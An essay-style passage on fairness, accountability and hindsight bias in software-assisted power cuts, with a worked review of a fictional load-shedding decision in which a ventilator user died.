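NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) describes FirstEnergy's operators as "complicit" because they didn't recognise that the alarm software had failed. The criticism has some basis, since phone calls had contradicted the operators' screens, but the meaning of those calls is much clearer to a reader who already knows about the failure. The BFU is more careful about the Tupolev's captain. It counts his crew's descent among the immediate causes of the collision, but adds that his decision is understandable from his point of view.

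To reduce both biases, the company can give a reviewer the log only up to the decision. She writes down what she would have done and how sure she is, and only then learns the result. Trainers can also disguise the case and run it with other operators. If nine out of ten make the same choice as the original operator, replacing that operator won't prevent the next accident. A bad result is a good reason to look for a fault, but it isn't evidence of a bad decision.

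### What the people affected are owed

When the company cuts off South to protect the region, people in South lose power so that people in North can keep theirs. The people in South didn't choose this, so they are owed more than an apology for the inconvenience.

Before winter, the company should tell residents that software helps recommend which area's power to cut, and how to register medical equipment. During an emergency, some areas get more notice than others. If South loses power within minutes and North two hours later, North has far more time to prepare. Warning everyone in the afternoon, when the forecast first shows a shortage, would be fairer but can add to the shortage. If 10,000 households respond by charging batteries and heating their homes, each drawing an extra 1 kW, demand rises by 10 MW. The company could warn people on medical equipment first and ask everyone else not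 to use more power.

Afterwards, the people affected should get reasons they can check. If they are told "We cut South first because our records showed the same hours without power in both areas", a resident can reply that her street had been off all afternoon, whereas "The system selected your area" gives her nothing to dispute. A remedy should correct the fault and compensate those it harmed.

People also need two ways to object, one for factual mistakes and one for disagreements about priorities. If a battery's recorded life is wrong, the company should correct it within days. If someone thinks the rule gives too little weight to patients or too much to firms, the objection should go to the regulator's public review, rather than to one employee who could change the rule after a phone call. People from both areas can answer the objection in the review, and the regulator should have to reply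 with reasons.

### Openness and security

Publishing everything would create new dangers. A list of the substations whose loss would do the most damage would help an attacker, and a list of homes with ventilators would invade patients' privacy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended procedures to prevent inappropriate disclosure of information.

Secrecy can also hide errors. In Texas, the critical lists left out most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed, and people can't point out omissions from a list they can't see. The fictional company can publish its rule, the weights and the hours each area has spent without power, since none of these reveals where to strike. It can let each site's owner check that site's entry and have an independent auditor examine the full list. If a review finds an exploitable weakness, the company can withhold that part of the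 review until it has fixed the weakness, and set a date for publishing it.

Investigators have published almost minute-by-minute accounts of both accidents, and the one on the blackout names the software product that failed. A company that cites security as its reason for not explaining a two-hour power cut should therefore have to say what an attacker could learn from the explanation.

### A short review of the 60 MW cut

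The company asks a reviewer from another grid company to examine the February evening when a man's ventilator stopped. She first receives the log up to 18:46, without being told that anyone died.

| Time | Event | Known to the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 to 17:50 | A cable fault cuts off the man's street in South | No |
| 18:41 | A line overloads and will disconnect at 18:51 | Yes |
| 18:42 | The operator has confirmed that the line's measurements are current | Yes |
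| 18:46 | She approves starting with South | Yes |
| 18:50 | The cut takes effect | Yes |
| 19:40 | The ventilator stops | No |

The reviewer writes that she is fairly sure she would also have approved South, and then sees the rest of the information. The man's battery could run for three hours when full, but the afternoon's fault had left it with ten minutes. An hour of charging had brought it to 50 minutes. At the same rate, another two hours would have brought it to 130 minutes, enough for a two-hour cut, so the company should have started with North. When engineers repeat the calculation with the afternoon's fault included, the software recommends North first.

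The only data the operator had confirmed were the line's measurements. She had also checked a second, independent meter, which correctly showed that the line was overloaded. Neither check tested whether the batteries in South were full. A call to the repair desk would have revealed the afternoon's fault, but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to call. The log for her shift had no entry about the fault because crews had repaired it ten minutes before the shift began.

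Trainers then disguise the case and give it to ten operators, nine of whom approve South. When the trainers add the line "outage records are five days old" to the screen, six of another ten call the repair desk, but four still miss the problem. The reviewers therefore recommend that the software stop ranking areas when its outage records are more than an hour old, and that the repair desk report every fault directly to the control room.

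It also examines the sixth step, watching the result. South has 200 registered users of medical equipment. Five employees making two-minute calls would need 80 minutes to reach them all, and the man had 50 minutes. If the company had sent everyone a text message when the cut began and 160 people had replied that they were safe, the same employees could have called the other 40 in 16 minutes, and someone might have reached him with a spare battery in time.

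The company sends the review to the man's family before publishing it, without his name or address. His daughter finds no error in the timeline, but she objects that the approved rule relies on how long a full battery lasts, although nobody's battery is always full. Because her objection is to the rule itself, the company passes it to the regulator, who has to answer it publicly before next winter.
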